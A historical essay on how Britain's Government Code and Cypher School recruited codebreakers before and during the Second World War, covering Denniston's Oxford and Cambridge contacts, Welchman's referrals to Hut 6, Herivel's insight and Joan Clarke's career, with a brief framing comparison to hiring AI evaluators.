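# How Bletchley Park recruited its codebreakers, and what that implies for hiring AI evaluators

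## Britain's codebreaking agency and its staff before the war

The Government Code and Cypher School (the School) was Britain's codebreaking agency from 1919 until 1946, when it became Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). In August 1939 it moved from London to Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire, where its staff read enemy wireless messages in large numbers during the war. About 200 people worked for the School when the war began. By January 1945, almost 9,000 worked at Bletchley Park alone.

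In an interview with the podcast Anglotopia (2026), the historian Christopher Smith said that planners expected to need only 200 to 400 people, because about that many had been enough in the First World War. The School therefore had to find thousands of recruits at short notice, for secret work that hardly anyone outside it had ever done. Since 2023 governments have been hiring people to test advanced AI systems, also a job that few applicants have held before.

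### From Room 40 to the School

During the First World War Britain had two codebreaking offices that developed separately. Room 40, in the Admiralty, worked for the navy, and MI1b, in the War Office, worked for the army. In 1919 the Cabinet decided on a single organisation for all the services, according to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)*. Few of the wartime staff were left to join it. Room 40 had shrunk from about 100 people to 15 after the war, according to Bletchley Park's *Alastair Denniston*. The Admiralty's candidate to head the new body was Denniston, a former language teacher who had run its codebreakers. He was chosen over the War Office's candidate, Major Malcolm Hay, according to History Today's *Beyond Bletchley*.

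The School opened on 1 November 1919. Its public task was to advise government departments on the security of their own codes, but a secret directive also told it to study "the methods of cypher communication used by foreign powers". Smith (2018), in *‘Bright chaps for hush-hush jobs’*, reports that it had 53 employees, half of them women in clerical and secretarial posts. Bokša, in *The evolution of the British secret service*, counts 25 cryptological and 28 clerical staff.

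In December 1919, in the School's first weeks, a member of Parliament asked whether the Admiralty meant to give pensionable posts to temporary army and navy officers when permanent civil servants were about to become redundant. The reply (Hansard, 1919) put the School's cost at about £21,000 a year and defended the officers as men with "qualifications not ordinarily required in the Civil Service". Some people joined more or less by accident. One was an army officer, apparently John Tiltman, who later became one of the School's senior cryptanalysts (people who work out how to read enciphered messages without the key). In a memoir held by the National Security Archive, he recalled that he came on a two-week attachment to help with a backlog of untranslated Russian messages, that the War Office kept him for a year, and that he never went back to his regiment.

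The Foreign Office took over the School in 1922 because most of the messages worth reading were by then diplomatic. From 1923 the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) also directed the School. This brought in little money, as the SIS itself had little to spare in peacetime, and Denniston later called the School "the poor relation of the SIS". Bokša, drawing on the intelligence historian John Ferris, puts the staff at about 80 to 90 up to 1935, of whom some 30 were cryptologists. The Treasury halted research into a British cipher machine around 1929. When Denniston pleaded for more people in 1935, the Treasury allowed him thirteen extra clerks, for six months at a time.

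Secrecy also held the School back. British governments published decrypted Soviet messages in 1920, 1923 and 1927 to score political points, and each time the Soviets changed their ciphers. After 1927 Moscow's diplomats used the one-time pad, in which sender and receiver share pages of random numbers. Nobody can break it if they use each page only once. Denniston concluded that the School's very existence had to be kept secret. In 1923 the armed services had wanted the School to approach university mathematicians and form a wartime reserve, but it had refused because it thought too many people would hear of it. Bokša considers this a mistake that Denniston corrected only in 1938, though Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, dates the first mathematical recruits to 1929 at the latest.

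### What the work consisted of

Reading an enemy's wireless messages took several kinds of worker, most of whom never solved a cipher. The first job was interception, which was done by a separate organisation, the Y Service. Its operators searched the airwaves from listening stations, wrote down what they heard, and sent it to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle dispatch rider. One of its largest stations, Beaumanor, had 196 radio sets and about 1,300 operators.

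Cryptanalysts then looked for the key, the setting shared by sender and receiver that turns the scrambled text back into words. Much of their success came from "cribs", guesses at part of a message's wording based on the form of earlier messages. If a station sends its report in the same format every morning, someone who has read last week's reports can guess how today's begins, compare the guess with the intercepted letters and work back towards the key.

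At Bletchley, a section called Hut 6 decrypted German army and air force messages and passed them to Hut 3, where linguists translated and interpreted them and sent them out. Harry Hinsley, a naval intelligence officer there and later a historian, thought this kind of analysis called "more for an immersion in detail than for experience at sea".

Clerks kept an index of what earlier messages had contained. Much of it was on punched cards, in a section that the British Tabulating Machine Company ran with about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians. Cryptanalysts relied on the index to find old messages quickly, which they needed to do to develop cribs.

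For its first two decades, the School filled its senior posts with linguists, historians and classicists, whose skill with words suited the work. In a simple cipher, where one letter always stands for another, the most common letter in a long English message probably stands for E, and a reader with a feel for the language can fill in the rest. A feel for vocabulary and grammar also helps with codebooks, which replace whole words with groups of figures.

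### Enigma and the bombe

That approach did not work against Enigma, the family of cipher machines that the German forces adopted between the wars. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and a set of wired wheels and lit a lamp showing the cipher letter. At least one wheel turned at every keystroke, so the same letter typed twice in a row usually produced two different cipher letters, and counting how often each letter appeared did not help. The receiver needed an identical machine with the same settings, which usually changed every day.

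Trying Enigma's settings one by one was hopeless. On the German army's 1939 version, the operator chose three wheels out of five and put them in any order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 arrangements. Each wheel had 26 starting positions, so the three together had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576. That makes 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 wheel settings, which a clerk testing one a minute, day and night, would take two years to try. The plugboard, on which cables swapped letters in pairs, multiplied that total by about 150 million million, the number of ways ten cables can pair off letters.

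By 1939 the School had largely given up on the advanced versions of Enigma that the German military used. Frank Birch, a veteran of Room 40 who later wrote the School's internal history, summed up the pre-war view that Enigma, if readable at all, might need "elaborate apparatus which had not yet been designed". That year the British learned that Polish cryptanalysts had succeeded for a time with apparatus of this sort.

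Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, designed the British machine, the bombe, and his fellow mathematician Gordon Welchman soon improved it. The bombe used a crib, a guess at part of the original message, to avoid trying every plugboard combination. At each position of the wheels, the wiring traced the consequences of one assumed plugboard pairing through the crib and the intercepted text. A wrong position nearly always produced a contradiction, such as one letter paired with two others, and the machine moved on. It stopped at the few positions that produced no contradiction, and staff checked those separately.

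The bombe was a cabinet over six feet high containing about ten miles of wire, and Smith puts the budget for the first one at £100,000. Many at the School doubted that it would work. *Historical background*, an account of the bombe project, says the first machine was running on 14 March 1940, while Smith says the prototype arrived in May. There were still as few as six bombes by late summer 1941.

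Each bombe needed about ten operators over twenty-four hours. Smith estimates from this that the 200 or so machines of 1945 took more than 2,000 people, nearly all of them Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. *Historical background* supports his estimate, counting 1,939 people and 211 machines in the project at the end of the war in Europe. From early 1944 the Colossus computers needed operators too. Post Office engineers had begun building them in 1943 to attack the German teleprinter cipher that Bletchley called Tunny.

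Machine ciphers therefore meant that the School needed thousands of operators and a small number of mathematicians who could see how to attack such ciphers. With more machines, the School read more messages, so it also needed more translators, more communications staff to send out the results, and more cooks to feed everyone.

### How many people worked there

Accounts differ a good deal on how many staff the School had. For 1939, History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018) gives 130, the host of Anglotopia gives 150, and Gandy, in *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*, a review of veterans' reminiscences, says "some hundred or so". The figures below come from the two historians who say most about the sources of their figures.

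| Date | Staff | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1919 | 53 | The School | Smith |
| 1920s to 1935 | 80 to 90 | The School | Bokša |
| September 1939 | about 200 | The School | Smith |
| Early 1941 | 900 | The School | Bokša |
| End of March 1943 | just under 3,800 | Bletchley Park | Smith |
| December 1944 | over 10,000 | The School, all sites | Smith |
| January 1945 | 8,955 | Bletchley Park | Smith |

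The most likely reason the 1939 figures disagree is that they count staff at different dates. The School enlarged its staff greatly just before the war, and the Bletchley Roll of Honour notes in *The Y Service 1939-1945* distinguish the staff who came to Bletchley in July from a war reserve who joined in September. The figure of 130 may well describe the School before the reserve arrived. The figure of 200 fits better with the School's later growth, because Bokša says that the staff quadrupled between late 1939 and early 1941, when it reached 900.

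The totals for the end of the war differ mostly because they count different sites. From 1941 the School took over other sites, some of them many miles away, chiefly to house bombes and their operators. In February 1942 about 250 people who worked on diplomatic and commercial messages moved back to London with Denniston. A total for the whole School includes all these people, but a total for Bletchley Park should leave them out. The figures still don't fully agree, since Smith puts Bletchley alone at around 8,000 in December 1944, nearly a thousand below the figure for the following month. So many people are unlikely to have arrived in four or five weeks, and the gap more likely comes from rounding or a different rule about which sites to include.

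These totals exclude roughly 10,000 Y Service staff, who belonged to other organisations but intercepted the messages Bletchley relied on.

### The evidence and its gaps

Of the three kinds of source for the history of the School's recruitment, the administrative papers are the most reliable for numbers. Bletchley compiled weekly staff returns from March 1942, so the later totals are more reliable than the earlier ones. There are fewer papers on hiring, and one file, The National Archives' *Staff matters at Bletchley Park including recruitment, pay and leave*, begins only in April 1941. The Roll of Honour draws on staff lists from 1939, 1940 and 1942, on a civilian list of 1948 with just over 2,000 names, and on forms that veterans and their families filled in decades later. Its compilers say that the civilian list is incomplete and that they do not understand all the grades.

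Payrolls can't fill the gaps in the record either, because ministries usually went on paying the people they lent to the School, and officials deliberately hid some of the spending. Published estimates for 1941–42 show £620,281 in Foreign Office salaries for the School, against £207,569 in the ministry's internal accounts. The pay of Post Office engineers on loan to the School appeared in an appendix under "free services rendered". Smith also found little on how the School chose its mechanics and other lower-grade staff, and he relies mostly on a few veterans' recollections.

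Senior insiders wrote the internal histories, mostly between 1945 and 1949. They had access to the files and fresh memories, but they were also describing their own decisions. Nigel de Grey, a wartime deputy director, wrote the one on policy and organisation. According to The National Archives' catalogue entry for *Allied Sigint Policy and Organisation* ("sigint" is signals intelligence), it exists only as a draft with his pencil corrections and further ones by Birch, the general editor. Birch had been one of the bombe's chief backers and had complained of "defeatism" among his colleagues in 1939, so his remarks on the doubters need some caution.

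Memoirs came last because the government kept Bletchley's work secret until 1974, when it let F. W. Winterbotham, a retired intelligence officer, publish a book about it. Denniston had died in 1961 without publishing his story. Bokša quotes Denniston's son as saying that after a few words to a publisher about Bletchley Park, GCHQ officials came to his father's cottage and made remarks about withholding his pension. Those who published in the 1970s and 1980s were writing at least thirty years after the events, while many of the documents were still closed. Smith mainly blames them for the popular picture of eccentric dons and crossword enthusiasts who muddled through to victory. Some of these writers had been senior officers from the same universities and clubs as the people they praised.

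These sources contain little about people who did badly. Paul Fetterlein, a veteran whom the Imperial War Museum interviewed, complained that newspapers report the successes but "don't mention those who were failures at it". He also passed on rumours of suicides among codebreakers who had got nowhere, but he had heard them in London and had known none of the people concerned, so they are weak evidence. The sources contain even less about candidates whom recruiters turned down. A few appear in Denniston's letters and none in the staff lists, so it is impossible to work out how often any recruiting method picked the wrong person or missed the right one.

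## Recruiting from Oxford and Cambridge, 1932 to 1939

Before the war the School looked for its senior staff almost entirely at Oxford and Cambridge. The habit came from Room 40 in the First World War. Its founder, James Alfred Ewing, had been a professor at Cambridge until 1903, and when he needed people quickly he asked his contacts there for young men with a gift for languages. After 1918 some of Room 40's codebreakers went back to university posts. Denniston, their old colleague, relied on them to find new staff. He wrote in a 1944 memoir that they "knew the type required."

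By 1944 Denniston had lost the command of Bletchley Park, so he had some reason to dwell on his prewar successes. The memoir did not appear until 1986, when his son arranged its publication, according to the history blog Coldspur. His letters from the 1930s are better evidence, because he wrote them while he was recruiting. Smith has examined a file of them at The National Archives.

### Letters to Oxford

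According to Smith, Denniston wrote to C. E. D. Peters of Oxford University in 1932, asking Peters to look out for possible recruits. He reminded Peters that in the First World War the Admiralty's bureau "was recruited almost entirely from the Universities". Smith's footnote, however, dates the letter 26 April 1935. The earlier year fits better, because in October 1935 Denniston thanked Peters for his help "in the past years", and by the later date Peters would have been helping for only six months.

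Denniston wrote the October letter the day after Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia). If relations with Italy grew worse, he wrote, he might need "trustworthy men with a thorough knowledge of Italian" for translation and intelligence work. Three days later he wrote again, pointing out that many dons (Oxford and Cambridge teaching staff) had offered to do this work in 1914–18 when they thought they could leave their posts. Peters had previously sent him candidates for the School's few vacancies, and Denniston now also wanted to know who would come in an emergency.

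He had reason to ask, because the School had more cables to read every year. In January 1937 he told the Treasury that his staff had handled 10,638 cables in the last quarter of 1934, 12,696 in the last quarter of 1935 and 13,990 in the last quarter of 1936, a rise of almost a third in two years. Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston* quotes the memorandum, in which he also said that his staff were coping with the latest increase only by working overtime.

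The School did not advertise these posts. University officials whom Denniston trusted drew up short lists of suitable men, and someone then approached the men privately but could not describe the job. Peter Calvocoressi, a senior intelligence officer at Bletchley, wrote in 1980 that wartime recruiters still worked this way. They went round colleges, clubs, boardrooms and public schools (Britain's older fee-paying schools) asking questions "that were veiled and yet understood". Over a glass of sherry they could convey that they wanted "bright chaps for hush-hush jobs".

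### The courses and the emergency list

From 1937 Denniston looked for dons who would promise in peacetime to join the School if war broke out. He visited both universities himself. His colleague Josh Cooper recalled that he dined with the fellows of several colleges and persuaded some of them to sign up for a "territorial training course". Cooper was comparing them to the Territorial Army, Britain's part-time military reserve.

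Frank Adcock, professor of ancient history at Cambridge and a veteran of Room 40, helped with the search by going through both universities' staff and student lists for likely names, according to *Cambridge Alumni* (Churchill College, Cambridge, 2022). Many lecturers then received a polite note asking whether they would serve their country in the event of war. One of them was Welchman, then at Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge, who agreed in 1938 to do secret work for the Foreign Office if war came.

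The courses on codes and ciphers began in 1938. Smith, citing Denniston's memoir, places them in the Oxford and Cambridge colleges, but accounts of the people who attended suggest they were held in London. Mavis Batey, who later broke ciphers at Bletchley, wrote that Alan Turing went to one of the first at Broadway Buildings, the School's London office. According to Churchill College, Welchman also trained in London, in March 1939, as did Dennis Babbage, another Cambridge mathematician. The colleges may also have hosted some shorter introductory sessions.

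Cooper thought it "hard to exaggerate the importance of this course", mainly because of the people it brought in. Alongside humanities scholars like those already on the permanent staff, Denniston had invited mathematicians, and the Enigma problem particularly attracted them. The course probably also helped both sides decide, since a don could find out roughly what the work involved, which the polite note had not told him, and the School could see whether he took to it.

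Those who agreed to come went on Denniston's "emergency list" of people to call up when war began. This suited an office with little money, because the dons kept their university jobs until then.

Turing had more contact with the School than most people on the list. According to Batey, Dilly Knox, the classicist who led the School's work on Enigma, invited Turing to meetings about its progress. Batey also passed on a report that the School let him take important papers back to Cambridge, which would have been surprising given Denniston's worries about secrecy.

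Another story about Turing before the war is almost certainly false. In it, he and Knox go to question a Polish engineer called Richard Lewinski, who had worked in the Berlin factory that made Enigma machines and then builds them a replica in Paris. Spartacus Educational repeats the story, but Coldspur describes Lewinski as an imaginary figure who can be traced to the writer Anthony Cave Brown.

### "Men of the Professor type"

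Early in September 1939 Denniston wrote that for some days he had been calling up "men of the Professor type" from the emergency list, and he attached their names and the dates they had joined. The Treasury had agreed to pay them £600 a year, which Smith calls generous. Denniston had spent two years finding these men and was now reporting who had arrived, although people often quote his phrase as if he were asking for professors in a panic.

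Ralph Erskine, a historian of codebreaking, published an article about this call-up in the journal *Cryptologia* in 1986. The table lists the eleven men named in *Wartime codebreaking*, a Jot101 blog post about the article.

| Recruit | College or employer | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Adcock | King's College, Cambridge | Ancient history |
| Frank Birch | King's College, Cambridge (former fellow) | History and the theatre |
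| Alan Turing | King's College, Cambridge | Mathematics |
| Patrick Wilkinson | King's College, Cambridge | Classics |
| James Passant | Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge | History |
| Gordon Welchman | Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge | Mathematics |
| Leonard Forster | Selwyn College, Cambridge | German |
| John Jeffreys | Downing College, Cambridge | Mathematics |
| Eric Vincent | Corpus Christi College, Cambridge | Italian |
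| T. S. R. Boase | Courtauld Institute, London (Oxford graduate) | Art history |
| Nigel de Grey | Medici Society, a publisher of art prints | Business |

Nine of the eleven came from Cambridge, and only Boase came from Oxford. Adcock, Birch and de Grey had all served in Room 40. Adcock, who had searched the lists, and Knox were both King's men, so the number of recruits from King's is probably due in large part to the recruiters' friendships there. Jot101's reviewer suspects cronyism and wonders whether a less prejudiced committee would have found people who broke the German ciphers sooner. Nobody can say, because the School didn't try another method at the time for comparison.

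Welchman reported to Bletchley Park on 4 September, the day after Britain declared war. Babbage, who had also trained beforehand, arrived in January 1940. Denniston returned to the universities to recruit after the war started. Hinsley said he was one of 21 undergraduates whom Denniston recruited within two months of the outbreak. Hinsley left St John's College, Cambridge, in November 1939 without finishing his degree.

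De Grey wrote in 1949 that direct contact with "Universities, secondary schools, etc." had produced "the original 60 high-grade people" and considerable numbers afterwards. He was looking back ten years, and it is unclear whether he counted Hinsley's group of undergraduates among the 60. Even if the figure is rough, 60 recruits would have tripled the School's mid-1930s total of about 30 cryptologists.

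Hinsley later praised Denniston's "great foresight" in going to the right places and choosing the right people, and Bletchley Park's biography of Denniston calls this recruiting perhaps his greatest contribution. Hinsley was one of the recruits, so he was not a neutral judge. The recruits' work is stronger evidence of Denniston's judgement. Turing and Welchman were responsible for the bombe, and by the end of 1939 Welchman was organising what became Hut 6. In the first year of the war Welchman also brought in several of his own students, and this way of recruiting soon became important.

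### What the School wanted and whom it left out

Denniston wanted very clever people, and he took a first-class degree from Oxford or Cambridge as the best sign of ability. He cared less about what they had studied. He also wanted men who were young and steady. In a letter of 1932 he ruled out anyone prone to "nerve weakness", and in 1937 he considered an applicant of 33 "too old". De Grey later explained that although young men seemed more likely to crack under the strain, the School thought older men too rigid to learn the work.

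Denniston cannot have applied the age limit to the dons on his emergency list. Adcock had held his chair since 1925, and Welchman was 33 when he reported to Bletchley. The limit probably applied to people joining the permanent staff, whom the School expected to train for a career. By August 1942 the School was willing to take senior translators of Italian up to age 40.

London University had little chance to put anyone forward. In May 1938 Denniston told a Foreign Office colleague that he was reluctant to tell the university about vacancies. He found it difficult to get in touch with London about "positions of a delicate nature", and the three or four candidates it had supplied at the last interview had "quite unsatisfactory" qualifications. That was very few people to judge a university by. The School had also partly caused the difficulty in getting in touch, since it had spent years cultivating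 contacts at Oxford and Cambridge and had few elsewhere. Smith found that Denniston wrote mainly to those two universities throughout the 1930s.

In the same letter Denniston explained that he had not told the women's colleges at Oxford and Cambridge about one post because the School already had a good female candidate on its staff. He evidently thought one female candidate was enough. The School changed its attitude to women as codebreakers only under the pressure of war, and only partly. The 1942 specification for Italian translators still asked for "men (if possible)".

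Around three-quarters of the scholarships at Oxford and Cambridge went to pupils from public schools, so a recruiter who looked only at those universities would mostly meet men whose families could afford school fees. The School had therefore passed over most of the able people in the country before it compared any candidates.

### Mathematicians and classicists

Denniston had long known that mathematicians might be good at codebreaking. Looking back on Room 40, he wrote that "a mathematical mind was alleged to be the best foundation". In February 1938 he told a correspondent that a man with such a mind was "probably the most suitable". But he added that several distinguished classicists were among the School's ablest members, and that someone with a taste for modern languages would do well too.

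He therefore saw no great need to change. The School had hired its first mathematicians by 1929 at the latest, but it hired few more until war was close. Peter Twinn, an Oxford mathematician, joined in February 1939 and worked on Enigma in Knox's small section. He may well have been the first mathematician the School assigned to Enigma, though popular accounts often wrongly call him its first mathematician.

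The School had also been slow to take up Enigma. In 1931, French intelligence gave it two photographed documents about setting and using the German machine, according to Hinsley's official history, which Coldspur quotes. The School showed little interest in working with the French and didn't ask them for more until 1936, when a version of Enigma came into use in Spain. Because the School was not seriously attacking the machine, it had less reason to look for mathematicians.

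Poland had made much faster progress with mathematicians. In July 1939, in a forest near Warsaw, Polish cryptanalysts told their British and French counterparts that they had been reading Enigma messages since 1933, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the context?* (2019). Britain was already recruiting mathematicians by then. Twinn had been at work for five months, Welchman had finished his training and Turing had been to Knox's meetings. The Poles had revealed little at an earlier meeting in January. Denniston wrote in 1944 that a closer liaison with the French, and through them with the Poles, "stimulated the attack" on Enigma, so the contact may have encouraged him. But Britain probably turned to mathematicians mainly because the School's own methods were failing against the German military machine.

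Even in September 1939, more of the recruits came from the humanities. Only three of the eleven men in the table were mathematicians. The British Academy (2015) lists more than a hundred people from the Bletchley Roll of Honour who were, or later became, humanities scholars, many of them classicists. The list covers the whole war and leaves out scientists, so it doesn't show what share of the codebreakers were humanities scholars.

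The British Academy gives two explanations for the preference for classicists. Schools at that time steered some of their brightest pupils, mostly boys, into Latin and Greek, and classicists were used to working with fragments of text and unfamiliar words. If the steering mattered most, Denniston could have found suitable recruits in any subject that clever people chose. If the practice with fragments mattered, a classics degree was preparation for the job.

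There is some evidence that classical training was useful for codebreaking. Hinsley compared the analysis of naval messages to elucidating a Latin text. Knox, who had studied damaged ancient documents as a fellow of King's, worked out a technique called "rodding" and used it to break the Enigma machine that Italy used in the Spanish Civil War. But the German army's Enigma had a plugboard, which the Italian machine lacked, and the attack on the army's machine came to depend on Turing's and Welchman's bombe.

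### School and college as a substitute for vetting

When Denniston asked Peters for "trustworthy men", he had little to judge them by except their background and the word of someone who knew them. Recruiters took a good school and an Oxford or Cambridge college as a sign that a man had learned to keep his word, and so would keep a secret. They judged young women from families they knew in much the same way. Keith Batey, a mathematician at Bletchley and Mavis's husband, said that the School's first two girls were daughters of men Denniston played golf with. Denniston knew the families, and trusted that the daughters "wouldn't go around opening their mouths". Batey can't have meant the first women at the School, which had employed women since 1919. He arrived only in 1940, so he probably heard the story from others.

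People from outside this circle had a harder time getting in. H. L. Swatton, a Post Office engineer, had an interview and then a practical test on various pieces of equipment before his transfer to Bletchley. Ken McConnell, an electrical engineer in the air force, remembered sitting an arduous exam. Smith contrasts this with how recruiters sounded out some cryptanalysts over drinks.

Calvocoressi still believed in 1980 that the staff's class had kept Bletchley's secret safe until 1974. Smith calls it an illusion that a gentleman's discretion was beyond question, and the make-up of the staff suggests he is right. Few of the thousands of people who worked for the School by the end of the war had been to Oxford or Cambridge, and the rest kept the secret too. The Official Secrets Act, which bound all of them for life, gave them another reason to stay silent.

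Men of the kind recruiters favoured did sometimes reveal secrets. Avery (2015) notes in *All the King's Men* that Ewing, the former Cambridge professor who had founded Room 40, gave a public lecture on its work about ten years after the First World War. The government did not prosecute him or, later, Winterbotham for his 1974 book, though Winterbotham is a weaker example because he had some official approval. By then the secret was already coming out abroad, in a Polish book of 1967 and a French one of 1973, where British law did not apply.

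John Cairncross did far more damage. He had studied at Trinity College, Cambridge, and he passed decrypts to Moscow while working in Hut 3 in 1942 and 1943. He was not quite the type Denniston had in mind, because he was a Scot from a modest family who had not been to a public school. In a letter to the novelist Graham Greene in 1991, he described MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as an "upper class specifically English outfit". He also arrived three years after the dons of 1939, by which time the School was drawing on many more sources of staff.

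Soviet intelligence had recruited Cairncross in 1937 through people he knew from Cambridge, where it too had been looking for bright young men with a future in government. His Cambridge degree was therefore no evidence that he could be trusted. One spy among thousands of people does not prove that a man's college was useless as a guide to his character, though successful spies are also the failures least likely to appear in the records.

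## Mathematicians and chess players recruited by colleagues, 1939 to 1943

In the autumn of 1939 Welchman became convinced that the School would soon be reading German army and air force Enigma, and that it had nobody to handle the messages. His staff at the time was two young women. He took a plan to Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, for a section that would work round the clock. One group would register the intercepted traffic, another would keep in touch with the listening stations, two more would search for each day's key, and a fifth would decode. Travis approved the plan in full, and the section became Hut 6.

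Welchman filled Hut 6 largely by referral, in which someone inside an organisation, or trusted by it, names a candidate. In *The Hut 6 Story* (1997), he admitted that he "quite shamelessly recruited friends and former students" and thought this was probably inevitable. Since recruiters could not describe the job, a candidate needed someone he trusted to tell him it was worth doing. The book first appeared in 1982, so Welchman was judging people he had chosen some forty years earlier.

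### Welchman's friends and pupils

The table gives the main recruits in this section whose route to Bletchley is known, with the person who brought each one in.

| Recruit | Brought in by | Connection | Arrived | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Milner-Barry | Welchman | Same year at Trinity College, Cambridge | About January 1940 | Hut 6 |
| John Herivel | Welchman | Pupil at Sidney Sussex College | Late January 1940 | Hut 6, later Tunny |
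| Hugh Alexander | Milner-Barry | Friend and fellow chess player | February 1940 | Hut 6, then Hut 8 |
| David Rees | Welchman | Pupil at Sidney Sussex College | By May 1940 | Hut 6, later Tunny |
| Joan Clarke | Welchman | Pupil in geometry | June 1940 | Hut 8 |
| Keith Batey | Welchman | Mathematics student at Trinity College | 1940 | Hut 6 |
| Max Newman | Patrick Blackett helped | Both had worked at Cambridge | 1942 | Tunny |

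Milner-Barry had studied classics at Trinity while Welchman studied mathematics. Milner-Barry then became a stockbroker, which he did not enjoy, and joined Hut 6 when it had about thirty people. He brought in his friend Alexander, who had read mathematics at King's and was director of research at the John Lewis Partnership, a group of department stores.

Welchman asked Milner-Barry to study the decoded messages and get to know the German stations that sent them. Milner-Barry found that many messages began and ended with long addresses and signatures that hardly changed, which made good cribs. He later succeeded Welchman as head of Hut 6. Alexander moved to Hut 8 in March 1941 and took over from Turing as its head in November 1942. Milner-Barry and Alexander were friends and lodged together, which helped when their sections were competing for the same few bombes.

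Welchman and John Jeffreys, a Cambridge friend who ran the search for keys in the early months, had taught mathematics students together for about two years before the war, and they persuaded several of the best to come to Bletchley. They had watched these students work on hard problems, so they knew more about them than they could have learned from degree results. With other recruits, Welchman relied on older impressions. He remembered that Harold Fletcher had come top in mathematics in the college entrance scholarship examinations of 1925. Fletcher turned out to be most useful as an organiser, and later helped prepare for the large number of bombes on order.

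Welchman also wrote to A. Robson, his old mathematics teacher at Marlborough College, a public school, and asked for his best young mathematicians. Welchman had not taught these boys, so he relied on Robson's judgement, and he was pleased with the result.

There was little formal interviewing. Welchman recorded one question. He asked June Canney, a doctor's daughter from Cambridge who soon became his secretary, whether she was colour-blind. She learned why when she reached Hut 6, where the staff marked each German key with a different coloured pencil. Other recruits were interviewed in London after a tutor had suggested their names, and Gandy reports that the interviewers asked whether they played chess, did crosswords or knew foreign languages.

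The method was not very discreet. According to The National Archives' *The Secret Listeners*, Keith Batey had some idea of what he was joining before he arrived, because students at his college were already gossiping about Welchman's disappearance and the bright pupils he was recruiting.

### Herivel's guess about the operators

Herivel had been at Bletchley for less than four months when Hut 6 lost its only working method of finding keys. German operators chose three letters as the starting position for each message and, until then, had enciphered them twice in a row. The repetition sometimes left a pattern that only certain settings could produce. Hut 6 had collected about a dozen messages with the pattern and stacked punched sheets for them on a lit table. Where light came through every sheet, the setting was still possible.

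On 10 May 1940, the day Germany invaded France, operators began enciphering the three letters only once, which made the sheets useless. Milner-Barry had plenty of cribs, but the improved bombes that could have used them were still months away.

Herivel had thought about what an operator did with his hands when he set up the machine for a new day. Each wheel carried a movable ring with the alphabet on it, and the daily key included the position of each ring. Herivel's reasoning went like this:

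1. To set a ring, the operator probably held the wheel with its clip facing him and turned the ring until the right letter stood against the clip.
2. He then put the wheel in the machine, with that letter still more or less facing him.
3. After he had done this three times and closed the lid, the three letters showing in the windows would be close to the day's ring settings.
4. For his first message he had to choose three letters, turn the wheels to them, and send them unenciphered at the start of the message. A lazy operator would leave the wheels alone and send the letters that were already showing.

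Hut 6 could not tell from a single message whether its sender had been lazy, so it compared many. Staff took each station's first message of the day on the Red key, which carried most of the important traffic, and plotted its three letters on a grid of 26 columns and 26 rows. They wrote the third letter in the square whose column matched the first letter and whose row matched the second. Letters chosen at random scattered across the grid, while those from lazy operators fell close together.

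In Welchman's example of thirty messages, four (GRI, HSK, GTK and FRJ) are close together. The left-hand ring was therefore probably at F, G or H, the middle one at R, S or T, and the right-hand one at I, J or K. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to try instead of 17,576.

The staff still needed the order of the wheels and the plugboard connections. Another bad habit among operators, which the staff called "sillies", helped them find these. Some operators chose letters by running down the diagonals of the keyboard. If one openly sent QAY, the first diagonal, his hidden three letters were quite likely WSX, the next diagonal. A correct guess gave three pairs of plain and enciphered letters, and a message in three parts could give nine. Herivel's method and sillies together often let Hut 6 find the Red key during the Battle of France. Churchill College credits David Rees, another of Welchman's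 pupils, with the first success using Herivel's method, in May 1940.

Herivel's guess didn't require advanced mathematics. He needed to know how the machine worked and to imagine someone using it carelessly. Welchman thought newcomers had an advantage here, since professional cryptographers might not see how "a mind with a different background" could defeat them. He was arguing in the 1980s that governments should let outsiders examine their secret communications, and Bletchley's example supported his argument.

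Welchman's own early months only partly support his view. Within three months of first seeing Enigma, he had two important ideas. The diagonal board, an extra set of connections that made Turing's bombe far more powerful, was new. The other idea was a method of stacking punched sheets. When he ran to tell Dilly Knox about it, Knox was furious because his team was already making the sheets, probably on a Polish plan. Welchman had reinvented the method because of secrecy and Knox's habit of not telling people things. Herivel was better placed because he worked among people who were already studying the operators' mistakes.

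### Joan Clarke's grade and pay

Welchman had supervised Clarke in geometry at Cambridge and knew how able she was. She had first-class results in both main parts of the mathematics course, although Cambridge then gave women only the title of a degree. She agreed to come once she had finished a further year of study. She learned beforehand that the job "didn't really need mathematics but mathematicians tended to be good at it", according to *Joan Elisabeth Lowther Clarke Murray*, a biography on the history of mathematics website MacTutor.

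Accounts differ about how Clarke started. According to MacTutor, she joined a large group of women doing routine clerical work in Hut 8 and soon moved to a table in the cryptanalysts' room. In *A Personal Contribution to the Bombe Story*, written under her married name, Murray, she recalled that on 17 June 1940 she began testing possible answers from the bombe after "the sketchiest of introductions" to Enigma, and that she misunderstood part of the procedure. Her own account is the better evidence for what she did that day. The School may well have graded her as a clerk even though she worked as a cryptanalyst in Hut 8.

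She earned £2 a week at first, or about £104 a year, compared with £600 for the dons recruited in 1939. The dons were older and more senior, so not all of that gap was due to her being a woman, but MacTutor says men with similar qualifications also earned significantly more than she did.

Spartacus Educational's *Joan Clarke* explains that her superiors could not simply promote her to a man's grade because the civil service resisted equal pay and rank. They instead made her a linguist, the grade the pre-war establishment reserved for women, though she spoke no foreign language. She enjoyed filling in a form with "Grade: Linguist, Languages: none!" Travis later told her that she might have to join the Wrens to earn much more, but she decided against it.

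In Hut 8, Clarke was one of the best at Banburismus, a statistical method Turing devised that compared messages to work out which Enigma wheels were probably in use. The German navy issued eight wheels and used three at a time, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders, and there were too few bombes to test them all every day. Banburismus cut the 336 orders to between 6 and 126, according to Erskine (2004), in *Murray [née Clarke], Joan Elisabeth Lowther*. Clarke was the only woman among the nine people who used it, and she was sometimes unwilling to hand over her work at the end of a shift.

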